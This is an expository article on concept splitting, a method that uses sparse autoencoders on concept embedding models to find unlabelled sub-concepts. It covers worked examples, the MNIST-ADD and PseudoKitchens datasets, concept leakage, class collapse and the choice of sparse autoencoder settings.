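# Concept splitting in embedding spaces

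## Concepts, coarse labels and concept embeddings

Concept splitting is a technique for finding, inside a trained neural network, finer concepts than the ones people labelled for it. Suppose a team has trained an image classifier on photographs labelled for whether they show an apple, but not for whether the apple is red. Without new labels, concept splitting looks for a pattern in the numbers the network computes for "apple" that separates red apples from the rest. *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) introduced the method under that name. The method is part of interpretability research, which tries to make the workings of neural networks understandable to people.

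An embedding is the list of numbers a network uses to represent an input or one concept in that input. It can hold more detail than the label specifies, so a search can find patterns for finer concepts such as "red apple". Showing that a pattern represents such a concept is harder than finding the pattern.

### What a concept is, and what its labels cost

In this field, a concept is a property that a person can recognise and name, such as "contains fruit". *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a function from inputs to numbers between 0 and 1, where 0 means absent, 1 means present and values in between mean partly present. Concept splitting mostly needs only 0 and 1.

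A second definition, from *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025), makes it clearer what "finer" means. It defines a concept as a set of descriptions paired with a set of objects. The objects are exactly those that satisfy every description, and the descriptions are exactly those true of every object. Adding "red" to "apple", for example, removes green apples from the set. The finer concept has more descriptions and fewer objects, all of which also belong to the coarser concept.

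Labels for fine concepts are expensive and often poor. Concept-based models are usually tested on CUB, a set of 11,788 bird photographs, each marked for 312 attributes, which makes nearly 3.7 million yes-or-no judgements. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, note that each judgement came from a single crowdworker with no expertise in birds, and that some workers would call a belly red where others called it rufous, a reddish brown. They therefore took a majority vote within each species and gave all birds of that species the same labels. This also removes real differences within a species, such as those between males and females. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the voted labels match the original ones on only about 82% of image–attribute pairs, or about 84% when they kept only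 the judgements that annotators were surest of.

Another problem with expert labels is that some features have too few positive examples to learn from. Koh and colleagues also used knee x-rays on which radiologists had marked 18 clinical features, and they had to drop eight of these because each was absent from at least 95% of the training data. A sub-concept can never be more common than the concept it refines, so the finer the label, the more images someone has to look through to find each positive example.

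Coarse labels can take almost no effort to produce. Hill and colleagues automatically derived 55 broad concepts, such as "plant" and "vehicle", for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They used WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings from general to specific, and suggest that language models could also supply coarse labels.

### From one number per concept to an embedding

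A concept bottleneck model is a classifier with two stages. The first stage, $g$, predicts the labelled concepts from the input $x$, and the second, $f$, predicts the answer from those concepts. The output is therefore $f(g(x))$, and the input can influence the answer only through the concept predictions. Koh and colleagues trained such models on triples, for example an x-ray, the radiologists' findings and an arthritis severity grade. The design allows interventions. If the model predicts a bone spur where a radiologist sees only an image artefact, she can overwrite that value and let $f$ recompute the grade. However, each concept gets a single number, which can carry little information beyond the label, so accuracy suffers when the task depends on an unlabelled property.

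Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, replaced the single number with a vector. Their concept embedding model (CEM) starts from an ordinary network that turns the input into a general-purpose vector $\mathbf{h}$. For each concept $i$, two small layers then compute two embeddings from $\mathbf{h}$, each a list of $m$ numbers:

$$\mathbf{c}_i^+ = a(W_i^+\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_i^+), \qquad \mathbf{c}_i^- = a(W_i^-\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_i^-)$$

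Here $a$ is a simple nonlinear function and the $W$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are learned weights. The positive embedding $\mathbf{c}_i^+$ stands for the concept being present, the negative embedding $\mathbf{c}_i^-$ for its being absent. A scoring function, shared by all concepts, reads both and outputs the probability $p_i$ that the concept is present. The model then mixes the two in that proportion:

$$\mathbf{c}_i = p_i\,\mathbf{c}_i^+ + (1 - p_i)\,\mathbf{c}_i^-$$

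The model concatenates the mixed embeddings of all $k$ concepts into one vector of $k \cdot m$ numbers and passes it to the task predictor, usually a single linear layer. Training minimises the task error plus a weighted error on the concept probabilities. It also randomly replaces $p_i$ with the true label, a quarter of the time in the published experiments, so that the finished model responds well when a person corrects $p_i$.

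A small invented case shows where the unlabelled detail can sit. Take $m = 2$ and two photographs, one of a red apple and one of a green apple, both with $p = 0.9$ for "apple" and both with negative embedding $(-1, 0)$. Let the positive embedding be $(2, 1)$ for the red apple and $(2, -1)$ for the green one. The mixtures are

$$0.9\,(2, 1) + 0.1\,(-1, 0) = (1.7,\ 0.9)$$
$$0.9\,(2, -1) + 0.1\,(-1, 0) = (1.7,\ -0.9)$$

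Both images have the same label and get the same probability, but they differ in the second number. This difference doesn't affect the concept part of the training error, which depends only on $p$. It may well reduce the task part if the right answer depends on colour. If the model had wrongly given the red apple $p = 0.1$, the mixture would have been $(-0.7, 0.1)$, with almost no trace of colour. A person who intervenes and sets $p$ to 1 restores the full $(2, 1)$.

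Real CEMs appear to store information in their embeddings that their concept probabilities lack. Saralajew and colleagues trained a CEM on CUB with the per-image labels, then fitted linear classifiers to predict the species. The classifiers reached about 52% accuracy using the concept probabilities alone and about 69% using the embeddings. But species is a task label, so the extra information about the bird need not correspond to any finer concept within, say, "has a red belly".

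### Positive and negative sub-concepts

Hill and colleagues call the labelled concept the parent and distinguish two kinds of sub-concept under it. A positive sub-concept can be present only when its parent is present, and a negative sub-concept only when its parent is absent. For example, if the parent is "this digit is greater than 3", then "this digit is 6" is a positive sub-concept and "this digit is 2" is a negative one.

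The condition holds in only one direction, since an image can contain fruit but no apples. Several positive sub-concepts can also hold at once, as when an image contains both apples and pears. Many concepts are neither positive nor negative sub-concepts. For example, "the light is on" can be true with or without fruit in the room, so it doesn't belong in a splitting of "contains fruit", even if the embedding encodes it.

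### The sparse autoencoder

Hill and colleagues extract these finer concepts from an embedding with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild its input by combining a few parts from a large set. They use the version that Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) developed for the internal activations of language models and describe in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies SAEs to vectors that describe pixels of the Earth's surface.

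An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. For an embedding $\mathbf{e}$ they compute

$$\mathbf{z} = S(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{e} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{e}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $S$ sets most values in the code $\mathbf{z}$ to zero and leaves none negative. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the embedding space, and together the columns form a dictionary. Each item in the dictionary is called a latent. A latent is active on an input when its value in $\mathbf{z}$ is above zero, and that value determines how much of its direction is added to the rebuilt embedding $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$. Training reduces the squared distance between $\mathbf{e}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$ while limiting the number of active latents. Some versions limit this number with a penalty term, while the version by Bussmann and colleagues sets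 its average directly.

In the two-apple example, an SAE with three directions, $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, and no biases can reconstruct the red apple's embedding $(1.7, 0.9)$ with the code $(1.7, 0.9, 0)$ and the green apple's embedding $(1.7, -0.9)$ with $(1.7, 0, 0.9)$. The first latent is active on both images, the second only on the red apple and the third only on the green apple. Red and green can each have their own latent because the SAE has more directions than the space has dimensions, which the literature calls overcompleteness.

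In Hill and colleagues' experiments, the dictionary has 12,288 latents, while each concept embedding has only 16 numbers. On average, 32 latents are active. That is about a quarter of one per cent of the dictionary, so the code is sparse relative to the dictionary, but it still uses twice as many latents as the embedding has numbers. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction from few latents and has no term for whether a person could name what a latent represents. Hill and colleagues list among their method's limitations that an SAE may return latents that mean nothing to anyone.

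### Two datasets

Two datasets from the same work serve as running examples because both have finer labels that can be kept out of training. Each image in the first, MNIST-ADD, shows two handwritten digits from 0 to 6, and the task is to predict their sum, which has 13 possible values. The model receives only two concept labels, "the first digit is greater than 3" and "the second digit is greater than 3". Labels for individual digits, such as "the first digit is 4", are held back in a concept bank, a set of finer labels used to check sub-concepts after they are discovered. The dataset has 10,000 training images, 2,000 validation images and 10,000 test images.

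These two labels provide very little information about the sum. If all 49 pairs of digits are equally likely, someone who knows both labels and always guesses the most likely sum is right for 13 of the 49 pairs, or about 27% of the time. Hill and colleagues' concept bottleneck model reached 23%. Their CEM, trained with the same two labels, reached 92%, close to the 94% of a network of the same design trained without concept labels. The CEM's task predictor receives only the two concept embeddings, so together they must contain a lot of information about which digits the image shows. The score alone does not show whether each digit's identity is in that digit's own embedding, which is where one would look for it when splitting the concept.

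The images in the second dataset, PseudoKitchens, look more like photographs. Hill and colleagues used the 3D graphics program Blender to render kitchens in which the ingredients for one of ten recipes lie on the worktops and tables, and the task is to name the recipe. Twelve of the 29 ingredients fall into three groups: fruit (apples, pears, bananas, pineapples and oranges), vegetables (potatoes, peppers, carrots, courgettes and onions) and pasta (spaghetti and macaroni).

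The model receives labels for the groups, such as "contains fruit", and for the 17 ingredients outside them. The twelve grouped ingredients, such as "contains apples", make up the concept bank. The dataset has 10,000 training images and 1,000 each for validation and testing, at 512 by 512 pixels. Kitchen layout, lighting, camera position and clutter vary at random, so an ingredient may be hidden or out of shot. The renderer records pixel by pixel which ingredients are visible.

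Because the recipes determine what appears together, the dataset has regularities that real kitchens lack. Mince occurs only in the chilli recipe, which has no fruit, so "contains mince" meets the definition of a negative sub-concept of "contains fruit" in this dataset, even though a real kitchen could contain both. Whether something counts as a sub-concept can therefore depend on the dataset as much as on the meaning of the words.

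Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Digging Deeper*, extended the dataset to PseudoKitchens-2, which has five varieties of apple, five of potato and three of pepper. Two new recipes bring the total to twelve, and some recipes now depend on the variety. Apple crumble uses only the third variety of apple, while salad uses any of the other four, so telling the varieties apart can help a model identify the recipe. The training labels are unchanged, so the concept bank still includes both "contains apples" and "contains green apples".

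### One level at a time

Concept splitting in its original form adds only one layer of sub-concepts beneath a labelled concept. It can split "fruit" to find "apple", or split "apple" to find "red apple" if "apple" was already a label. It does not find "apple" within "fruit" and then split "apple" again, because each split starts from the embedding of a labelled concept, and a newly discovered "apple" has no embedding of its own in the original model.

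Splitting "fruit" could turn up a latent that is active only on red apples, because every image that contains a red apple also contains fruit. The method would then list both "apple" and "red apple" as sub-concepts of "fruit", without recording that "red apple" falls under "apple". To recover this second level, *Digging Deeper* replaces the ordinary SAE with a nested one, in which each latent has its own smaller dictionary that is used only when that latent is active.

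## Checking that the embedding holds the finer distinction

A sparse autoencoder will produce latents from any set of embeddings, even one that doesn't distinguish red apples from green ones. So before splitting "apple", it makes sense to check whether the embeddings of red and green apples differ. Nobody trained the embedding to separate them, so any difference probably came from the pretrained encoder. It then survived training, either because it helped with the task or because training on the coarse label didn't remove it.

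### The encoder sets the limit

Hill and colleagues build all their models on CLIP ViT-L/14, a network that learned to match images with their captions. They keep its weights fixed and compute its output for every image in advance, so training on coarse labels cannot erase anything from that output. Information can be lost only in the small trained layers that follow, which reduce the output to 16 numbers per concept embedding.

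Those layers can't add information about the image either. Each concept embedding is a function of the encoder's output $\mathbf{h}$, so two images with the same $\mathbf{h}$ also have the same embeddings. If the encoder maps two varieties of potato to nearly the same vector, no splitting method will separate them reliably.

The encoder also affects which things are grouped together. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, trained SAEs on CLIP's image embeddings and found a general latent for "pool" whose more specific latents covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. They attribute the grouping to CLIP's training on captions, where these scenes share a word. Splitting a broad concept such as "leisure" using CLIP could therefore produce a sub-concept "pool" that includes scenes that look little alike. An encoder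 trained only on images would have no obvious way to learn this grouping.

"Pool" is only one example. Grandien and colleagues repeated their measurements with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, and with the image encodings of the Gemma-4 model, and the overall scores followed similar trends. But those scores measure how well general and specific latents fit together, so two encoders could have similar scores and still group different things together.

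### How the task keeps finer information

The "greater than 3" labels in MNIST-ADD are too coarse to determine the sum. For example, 4 + 2 and 5 + 2 have the same labels but different sums. A model that gave the images of 4 and 5 the same embedding would get at least one of these sums wrong, so reducing the task error favors different embeddings. This is why the CEM does much better than the concept bottleneck model on this task.

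The task requires only the sum. The pairs 4 + 5 and 5 + 4 have the same labels and the same sum, so the training error does not penalise a model for confusing them. The network could store the sum directly. It could also store the first digit in the second digit's embedding, because it computes both embeddings from the same $\mathbf{h}$.

The task in PseudoKitchens-2 creates less need for the embedding to distinguish varieties of apple. The variety helps to tell apple crumble from salad, but crumble also contains sugar, flour and butter, and salad is the only recipe with both fruit and vegetables. The coarse labels identify all twelve recipes when every ingredient is visible, so the variety helps mainly when the camera misses an ingredient.

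The accuracies fit this reading. On PseudoKitchens-2, Hill and colleagues report 60% for the concept bottleneck model, 59% for the CEM and 63% for a network without concept labels. The CEM's larger embeddings did not improve its accuracy on the task. Even so, splitting them produced matches for most of the apple, potato and pepper varieties in every run. A model retrained to predict the discovered varieties reached a mean ROC-AUC of 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The information about varieties probably comes more from CLIP than from the recipes.

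### What coarse labels leave behind

An embedding can keep fine distinctions even without a pretrained encoder or a task that rewards them. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into five pairs such as "airplane or dog" and "cat or ship", then trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, on the merged labels alone.

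Yang and colleagues found that each of the five tight clusters contained two smaller ones, which matched the original classes and were still visible after 1,000 passes through the training data. Earlier research on neural collapse gave reason to expect that nothing finer would remain. In neural collapse, training continues after a classifier has stopped making errors on its training data, and its last-layer vectors for images with the same label shrink towards a single point. Yang and colleagues measured this shrinkage and confirmed that it occurred alongside the smaller clusters.

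To measure how much of the finer distinction had survived, the researchers reduced the vectors to two dimensions, used a clustering algorithm to divide each merged class into two groups, and trained a linear classifier on the ten groups. The classifier assigned more than 93% of test images to the correct original class, about as many as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The researchers did help the procedure by setting the number of groups to two and using the true labels to match each group to a class.

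The sub-concepts of a real concept usually resemble each other, unlike airplanes and dogs. Yang and colleagues therefore also trained on CIFAR-100 with its 20 official groups of five related classes, which separated only partly. Bicycles overlapped with motorcycles, though both stood apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains, and crabs overlapped with lobsters. The same classes separated much better when the researchers merged them at random. Two varieties of potato are more like bicycles and motorcycles than airplanes and dogs, so the 93% is a poor guide to what to expect when splitting a natural concept.

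The result also depends on the network and how it is trained. Yang and colleagues saw the fine structure in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG networks. The strength of the structure varied with the learning rate and with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

### When the finer distinction disappears

In the extreme case, called class collapse, every image in a class has the same embedding and there is nothing left to split. Most of the theory concerns supervised contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to place images of the same class close together and images of different classes far apart. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, studied a mixture of two losses:

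$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Sup}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Self}}$$

The supervised part pulls together all images of a class. The self-supervised part ignores the classes and pulls together only altered copies of the same image. Lee and colleagues proved exactly when the best possible embeddings avoid collapse. For $m$ classes with many images each, the condition approaches

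$$\alpha > \frac{m}{m - 1 + e^{\,m/((m-1)\tau)}}$$

where $\tau$, the temperature, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar pairs. With ten classes, $\alpha$ must exceed about 0.55 at $\tau = 0.5$ and about 0.80 at $\tau = 0.9$. At $\tau = 0.1$, a common setting, the threshold is close to zero.

Lee and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes at $\tau = 0.1$ and tested its features with linear classifiers on eleven other datasets. Average accuracy was 68.0% with the supervised loss alone, 69.1% with an equal mixture and 63.1% with no class information. The model trained with the supervised loss alone was closest to collapse, but it scored only about one point below the best. However, they measured the near-collapse at the output of a final module, which they removed before fitting the classifiers. The layer that the classifiers used may have kept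 more detail. A check for a sub-concept should therefore use the same embedding that the SAE will receive.

A CEM has no loss that pulls embeddings with the same label together, because its concept error depends only on the predicted probability. This makes collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* reports that the structure of the images appears early in training and the structure of the labels later. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) describes a similar order for supervised contrastive learning, where networks learn sub-class features early and then unlearn them. It proves that a network can minimise the supervised loss without collapse, but that the minimising solution with the smallest norm does collapse. Networks probably unlearn these features because gradient descent, the standard training procedure, tends to favour simple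 solutions.

### The same information as a defect

Many researchers regard extra information in a concept's embedding as a fault, which they call concept leakage. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes it as the most fundamental drawback of learning concepts from labels.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example of how a concept's value can carry information about something else. A model recommends cancer treatment from biopsy images, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in its value for tumour grade. A doctor who looks at the grade can't see this. If she corrects the grade, she may also change the hidden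 information, which would shift the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

A model can have this problem and still score well on ordinary accuracy measures. Parisini and colleagues compared two bottleneck models that both predicted the concepts and the task with about 99% accuracy on a small artificial dataset. When they replaced all the predicted concepts with the true values, one model was as accurate as a classifier trained on the true concepts, while the other was 30 percentage points less accurate.

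They measure leakage about the task by comparing the learned representation $\hat{c}_i$ of a concept with its true label $c_i$:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer $y$, and $I$ is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. In MNIST-ADD, if all pairs of digits are equally likely, the uncertainty about the sum is 3.50 bits. Knowing whether the first digit is greater than 3 removes 0.37 bits, and knowing the digit itself removes 0.70. An embedding that held only the first digit would therefore have a leakage score of about 0.09, although it would be ideal for splitting. By this definition, concept splitting on MNIST-ADD depends on leakage.

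Parisini and colleagues conclude that CEMs favour accuracy over interpretability, since their predictions rely on information that the displayed probabilities don't reveal. Concept splitting partly addresses this problem by trying to identify and name the hidden information. But it is still vulnerable to another kind of leakage they found in CEMs, in which one concept's embedding contains information about a different concept. If the first digit's embedding also encodes the second digit, the SAE may return "the second digit is 5" as a sub-concept of "the first digit is greater than 3".

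*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) is a reply to the critics by a co-author of both concept-splitting papers. He argues that real label sets are nearly always incomplete, so a model restricted to the labelled concepts must lose accuracy. He calls leakage benign when the representation keeps whatever the labels miss about the task and the information about each labelled concept stays in the part that an intervention changes.

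His main experiment used CUB with only 22 concepts. One model passed 500 unlabelled values to its task predictor alongside the 22 concepts, and its training included an extra penalty for task errors made when all the concepts were set to their true values. It reached 73.3% accuracy, against 47.6% for a bottleneck model designed not to leak. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well and relied on similar ones. Of the five inputs with the largest weights for each species, they shared 4.3 on average. Without the extra penalty, the overlap fell to 2.0. Espinosa Zarlenga also concedes that some leaky models almost stop responding to interventions when trained without the penalty.

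This is good evidence that leakage need not ruin interventions, but it is weaker support for concept splitting. Splitting requires the extra information to be in the right concept's embedding and to refine that concept. The leaked information in that model is in 500 values that belong to no concept, so it has no parent concept to be split under.

### A test with perfect information

Hill and colleagues tested their method on embeddings that certainly contained the finer distinction. For MNIST-ADD, they replaced each positive embedding with a one-hot vector, which has a single non-zero entry whose position identifies the digit. They split these vectors and used the resulting labels to train a hierarchical concept embedding model (HiCEM), a CEM that also predicts sub-concepts. On test images, this model's mean ROC-AUC for the discovered digits was 1.00, against 0.93 for a HiCEM whose labels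 came from real CEM embeddings.

The splitter therefore works when the information is present in its plainest form. The experiment doesn't establish Hill and colleagues' broader suggestion that the method can be applied to any embedding space that encodes sub-concepts. A one-hot vector already gives each digit its own direction and uses one direction at a time, which is the kind of code an SAE is supposed to produce. Real embeddings encode many properties in 16 numbers, so the properties' directions may overlap. A more informative test would compress the one-hot vectors, mix in unrelated information and find where recovery fails.

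The difference between 1.00 and 0.93 is also hard to interpret, because the CEM's embeddings may lack some information about the digits or the SAE may have failed to extract it. CLIP is probably not the cause, since both HiCEMs predict the digits from CLIP's output, one of them almost perfectly.

### A supervised probe as an upper bound

A supervised probe can help to separate these explanations. It is a simple classifier trained on a small hand-labelled sample to predict the sub-concept from the embedding. *Perfectly Balanced* (2022) calls the general idea coarse-to-fine transfer, which means measuring how well an embedding trained on coarse classes distinguishes finer ones. To check for "red apple", one would collect a few hundred images in which the CEM detects an apple, mark those with red apples, fit a linear classifier to half of the embeddings and test it on the other half.

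An SAE latent is active when a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers exceeds a threshold, so it is a linear classifier like the probe, but learned without labels. The accuracy of the best linear classifier for "red apple" is therefore an upper bound on the accuracy of any single latent. If a well-fitted probe does no better than always giving the more common answer, no latent will detect red apples, however large the dictionary is.

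A small sample gives only an estimate of that bound. With 16 numbers per embedding, a few hundred images should usually be enough, but a rare sub-concept needs more, since the sample must contain enough positive examples. The bound also doesn't apply to a HiCEM trained on the discovered labels, because that model uses the encoder's output, which may contain information that the original embedding had lost.

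If a probe on the encoder's output succeeds and one on the concept embedding fails, the CEM's own layers lost the distinction. If both fail, a different encoder may be needed. A probe trained on shuffled labels shows how high a score can get by chance. The fit is also worth repeating on several random splits of the sample. Parisini and colleagues found that an older leakage score, which relies on small trained networks, varied widely between runs and stayed well above zero even for models that cannot leak.

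A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. In PseudoKitchens-2, the third variety of apple often appears near flour, sugar and butter because apple crumble uses all of them, so the probe might detect baking ingredients instead of the apple. Limiting the sample to fruit salads and smoothies, which can be made with any variety, removes this clue.

Even a sound positive result doesn't guarantee that the SAE will find the sub-concept. The probe is trained on labels that mark the distinction, while the SAE is trained to reconstruct the embedding accurately. A difference that accounts for very little of the variation in the embedding, like the small clusters in the CIFAR-10 experiment, may therefore be easy for a probe to find and still not get its own latent.

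## Splitting the concept with a sparse autoencoder or by clustering

Concept splitting looks for distinctions without using labels for them, whereas a probe can only find a distinction that someone has already thought of and labelled. Hill and colleagues mainly use sparse autoencoders for this, but they also tried clustering, which sorts the embeddings into separate groups.

### From a trained model to new labels

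The method starts with a trained CEM and its training images. To split a single concept, such as "contains an apple":

1. Run the CEM on every training image.
2. For each image, store the concept's mixed embedding $\mathbf{c}_i$ and its predicted probability $p_i$.
3. Divide the embeddings into a "present" set, where $p_i$ is above 0.5, and an "absent" set with the rest.
4. Train one SAE on each set.
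5. Set an activation threshold for each SAE, below which a latent's value counts as zero.
6. Turn each latent into a new label. An image gets a 1 if the latent is active on it and a 0 otherwise. Images from the other set always get a 0.

Every latent is a candidate sub-concept. Latents from the "present" set give positive sub-concepts, and latents from the "absent" set give negative ones. (One sentence in Hill and colleagues' paper names the "absent" set for both, which contradicts their own definition and is evidently a misprint.)

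Step 3 uses the model's predictions, even though the true labels are available, because $p_i$ determines which of the two embeddings dominates the mixture. The red apple that the model wrongly scored at 0.1 had the mixed embedding $(-0.7, 0.1)$, which is close to the embedding for "no apple", so it would be out of place among the other apples. However, the model's mistakes carry over. That red apple goes into the "absent" set and gets a 0 for every positive sub-concept, including "red apple".

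Step 6 also means that a latent from the "present" set can never have the label 1 on an image where the CEM predicts no apple, so it has the form of a positive sub-concept whatever it responds to. If the embedding also encodes whether the light is on, the SAE may return a latent for that, and the resulting label would mean something like "apple with the light on".

Hill and colleagues then train a HiCEM on the original and new labels. They include only the latents they could match to a held-back label or, for ImageNet, those they had selected for a study with human judges.

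### How the autoencoder picks its active latents

An SAE computes a value for every latent on every input, and most of these values have to become zero. The simplest rule, TopK, keeps the $k$ largest values for each input. This gives every input the same number of active latents, regardless of how much there is to represent.

The BatchTopK rule pools the values from a whole batch of $n$ inputs and keeps the $n \cdot k$ largest, so the average is still $k$ per input but the number can vary between inputs. When Bussmann and colleagues trained an SAE with this rule on the internal activations of GPT-2 Small, some inputs activated one latent and others more than 80. Most of the inputs that activated very few latents were start-of-text markers, which carry little information.

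Under this rule, whether a latent is active on an image depends on which other images are in the batch. That would make for unstable labels, so after training a fixed threshold replaces the rule. Bussmann and colleagues estimate it as

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{X}\big[\min\{\,z_{ij}(X) : z_{ij}(X) > 0\,\}\big]$$

where $z_{ij}(X)$ is the value of latent $j$ on input $i$ of batch $X$. In words, they take the smallest value that survived in each batch and average it over several batches. An earlier post about the same method, *BatchTopK a simple improvement for TopK SAEs*, reports that the fixed threshold even improved reconstruction slightly, probably because the batch rule amounts to a noisier version of it. There is one threshold for the whole dictionary, so a latent whose values tend to be small will rarely count as active, even if it tracks a real concept.

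A latent whose value is never among the largest doesn't contribute to the reconstruction, so ordinary training can't improve it. To revive such "dead" latents, Bussmann and colleagues add a small term to the training error that trains these latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss.

### Six apples

Suppose a CEM predicts an apple in six photographs and represents each with three numbers. Suppose also that a trained SAE has four latents, with directions $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$, $(0,-1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. If the encoder uses the same directions and no biases, each latent's value is how far the embedding extends in its direction, or zero if the embedding points the other way.

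| Photograph | Embedding | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: red | (1.6, 0.9, 0.1) | **1.6** | **0.9** | 0 | 0.1 |
| B: red, sliced | (1.7, 0.8, 0.6) | **1.7** | **0.8** | 0 | **0.6** |
| C: red | (1.5, 0.7, 0) | **1.5** | **0.7** | 0 | 0 |
| D: green | (1.6, −0.8, 0.1) | **1.6** | 0 | **0.8** | 0.1 |
| E: green | (1.7, −0.9, 0.2) | **1.7** | 0 | **0.9** | 0.2 |
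| F: yellow | (1.5, 0.1, 0.2) | **1.5** | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |

With $k = 2$ and a batch of six, BatchTopK keeps the 12 largest values, shown in bold, and sets the other five positive values to zero. This leaves the sliced apple with three active latents and the yellow apple with one. TopK would have kept exactly two for each photograph, removing latent 4 from the sliced apple and keeping it for the yellow apple.

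The smallest value kept in this batch is 0.6. If the smallest in another batch is 0.4, the threshold is their average, 0.5. The new labels are then:

- Latent 1: present in all six photographs.
- Latent 2: present in A, B and C.
- Latent 3: present in D and E.
- Latent 4: present in B.

Every photograph in which the CEM predicts no apple gets a 0 for all four latents. Latent 1 just repeats the parent concept. Latents 2 and 3 separate the red apples from the green ones. The SAE outputs only numbers, so someone still has to work out that latent 2 means "red".

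Now let $k = 3$, the same as the number of dimensions. The SAE can now keep 18 values, but only 17 are positive, so it keeps all 17, the smallest of which is 0.1. If other batches give the same minimum, the threshold is 0.1. Latent 2 is then active on the yellow apple as well, and latent 4 is active on five of the six photographs. The SAE now reconstructs every embedding exactly, which it did not do with $k = 2$, but its labels are worse.

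### When k exceeds the number of dimensions

Hill and colleagues use the same settings for every dataset: 16 numbers per embedding, 12,288 latents and an average $k$ of 32. They train for 300 epochs (passes through the data) with a learning rate of 0.0003.

The SAE settings are the defaults in Bussmann and colleagues' code, which was written for language models. GPT-2 Small's activations have 768 dimensions, so a dictionary of 12,288 latents is 16 times the number of dimensions, and 32 active latents are about 4% of the number of dimensions. A CEM embedding has 16 dimensions, so the same dictionary is 768 times the number of dimensions, and there are twice as many active latents as dimensions.

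Other work on embeddings uses proportions much closer to those of language-model SAEs. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on 1,536-dimensional embeddings of scientific abstracts. They used 16 to 128 active latents per embedding, at most about 8% of the number of dimensions, and dictionaries with two to nine times as many latents as the embeddings had dimensions.

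Hill and colleagues don't discuss what happens when $k$ is larger than the embedding, but part of the answer follows from linear algebra. A dictionary can reconstruct every embedding exactly with 32 working latents, one for the positive direction and one for the negative direction of each of the embedding's 16 numbers. At most 16 of them are active on any embedding, since a number can't be both positive and negative, and that is no more than half of the active latents allowed. No other dictionary can do better on the training objective, yet these latents record only the sign and size of each raw number. With these settings, the limit on active latents hardly constrains the reconstruction, so good reconstruction is no evidence that the SAE has separated any concepts.

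The small amount of data adds to the problem. If all digits are equally common in MNIST-ADD, about 4,300 of the 10,000 training images have a first digit greater than 3. The SAE for those images has nearly three times as many latents as images, and uses about 405,000 weights to reconstruct about 69,000 numbers. With 32 active latents per image and none dead, the average latent is active on only about 11 images. A latent for "the first digit is 4" would have to be active on more than 1,400.

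Even so, Hill and colleagues found latents that match the digits well, possibly because picking 32 latents out of 12,288 still has an effect, even if it reduces accuracy only slightly. The largest values tend to belong to latents that point in nearly the same direction as the embedding, so each latent may come to cover a neighbourhood of similar embeddings, much as a cluster does. Where the images of a digit lie close together, some of these neighbourhoods will fit that digit.

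Some latents may also match a concept moderately well by chance, without any training, because a large dictionary can cover a 16-dimensional space fairly well. Of 12,288 random directions in such a space, about nine lie within 45 degrees of any given direction. In 768 dimensions, there would almost certainly be none. If "red" and "green" differ along one direction and the other variation is equal in all directions, a latent 45 degrees away from that direction still keeps about 70% of the separation between them. Splitting the same embeddings with an untrained dictionary of the same size would show how much of the result comes from training, but Hill and colleagues report no such comparison.

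A badly chosen $k$ can make an SAE's latents mix several directions together. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tested this on artificial vectors in 100 dimensions, built from 50 known directions with an average of 11 present at a time. An SAE with $k = 11$ recovered all 50. With $k = 18$, some latents were mixed, though many were still correct, and with $k = 5$ every latent was affected.

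Too small a $k$ does more damage because when two properties often occur together and the SAE can't activate a latent for each, it can reduce its error by combining them in one latent. At $k = 5$, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built from the true directions. In PseudoKitchens, garlic and spice appear together in five of the ten recipes, so a very small $k$ could cause the SAE to merge them into a single latent.

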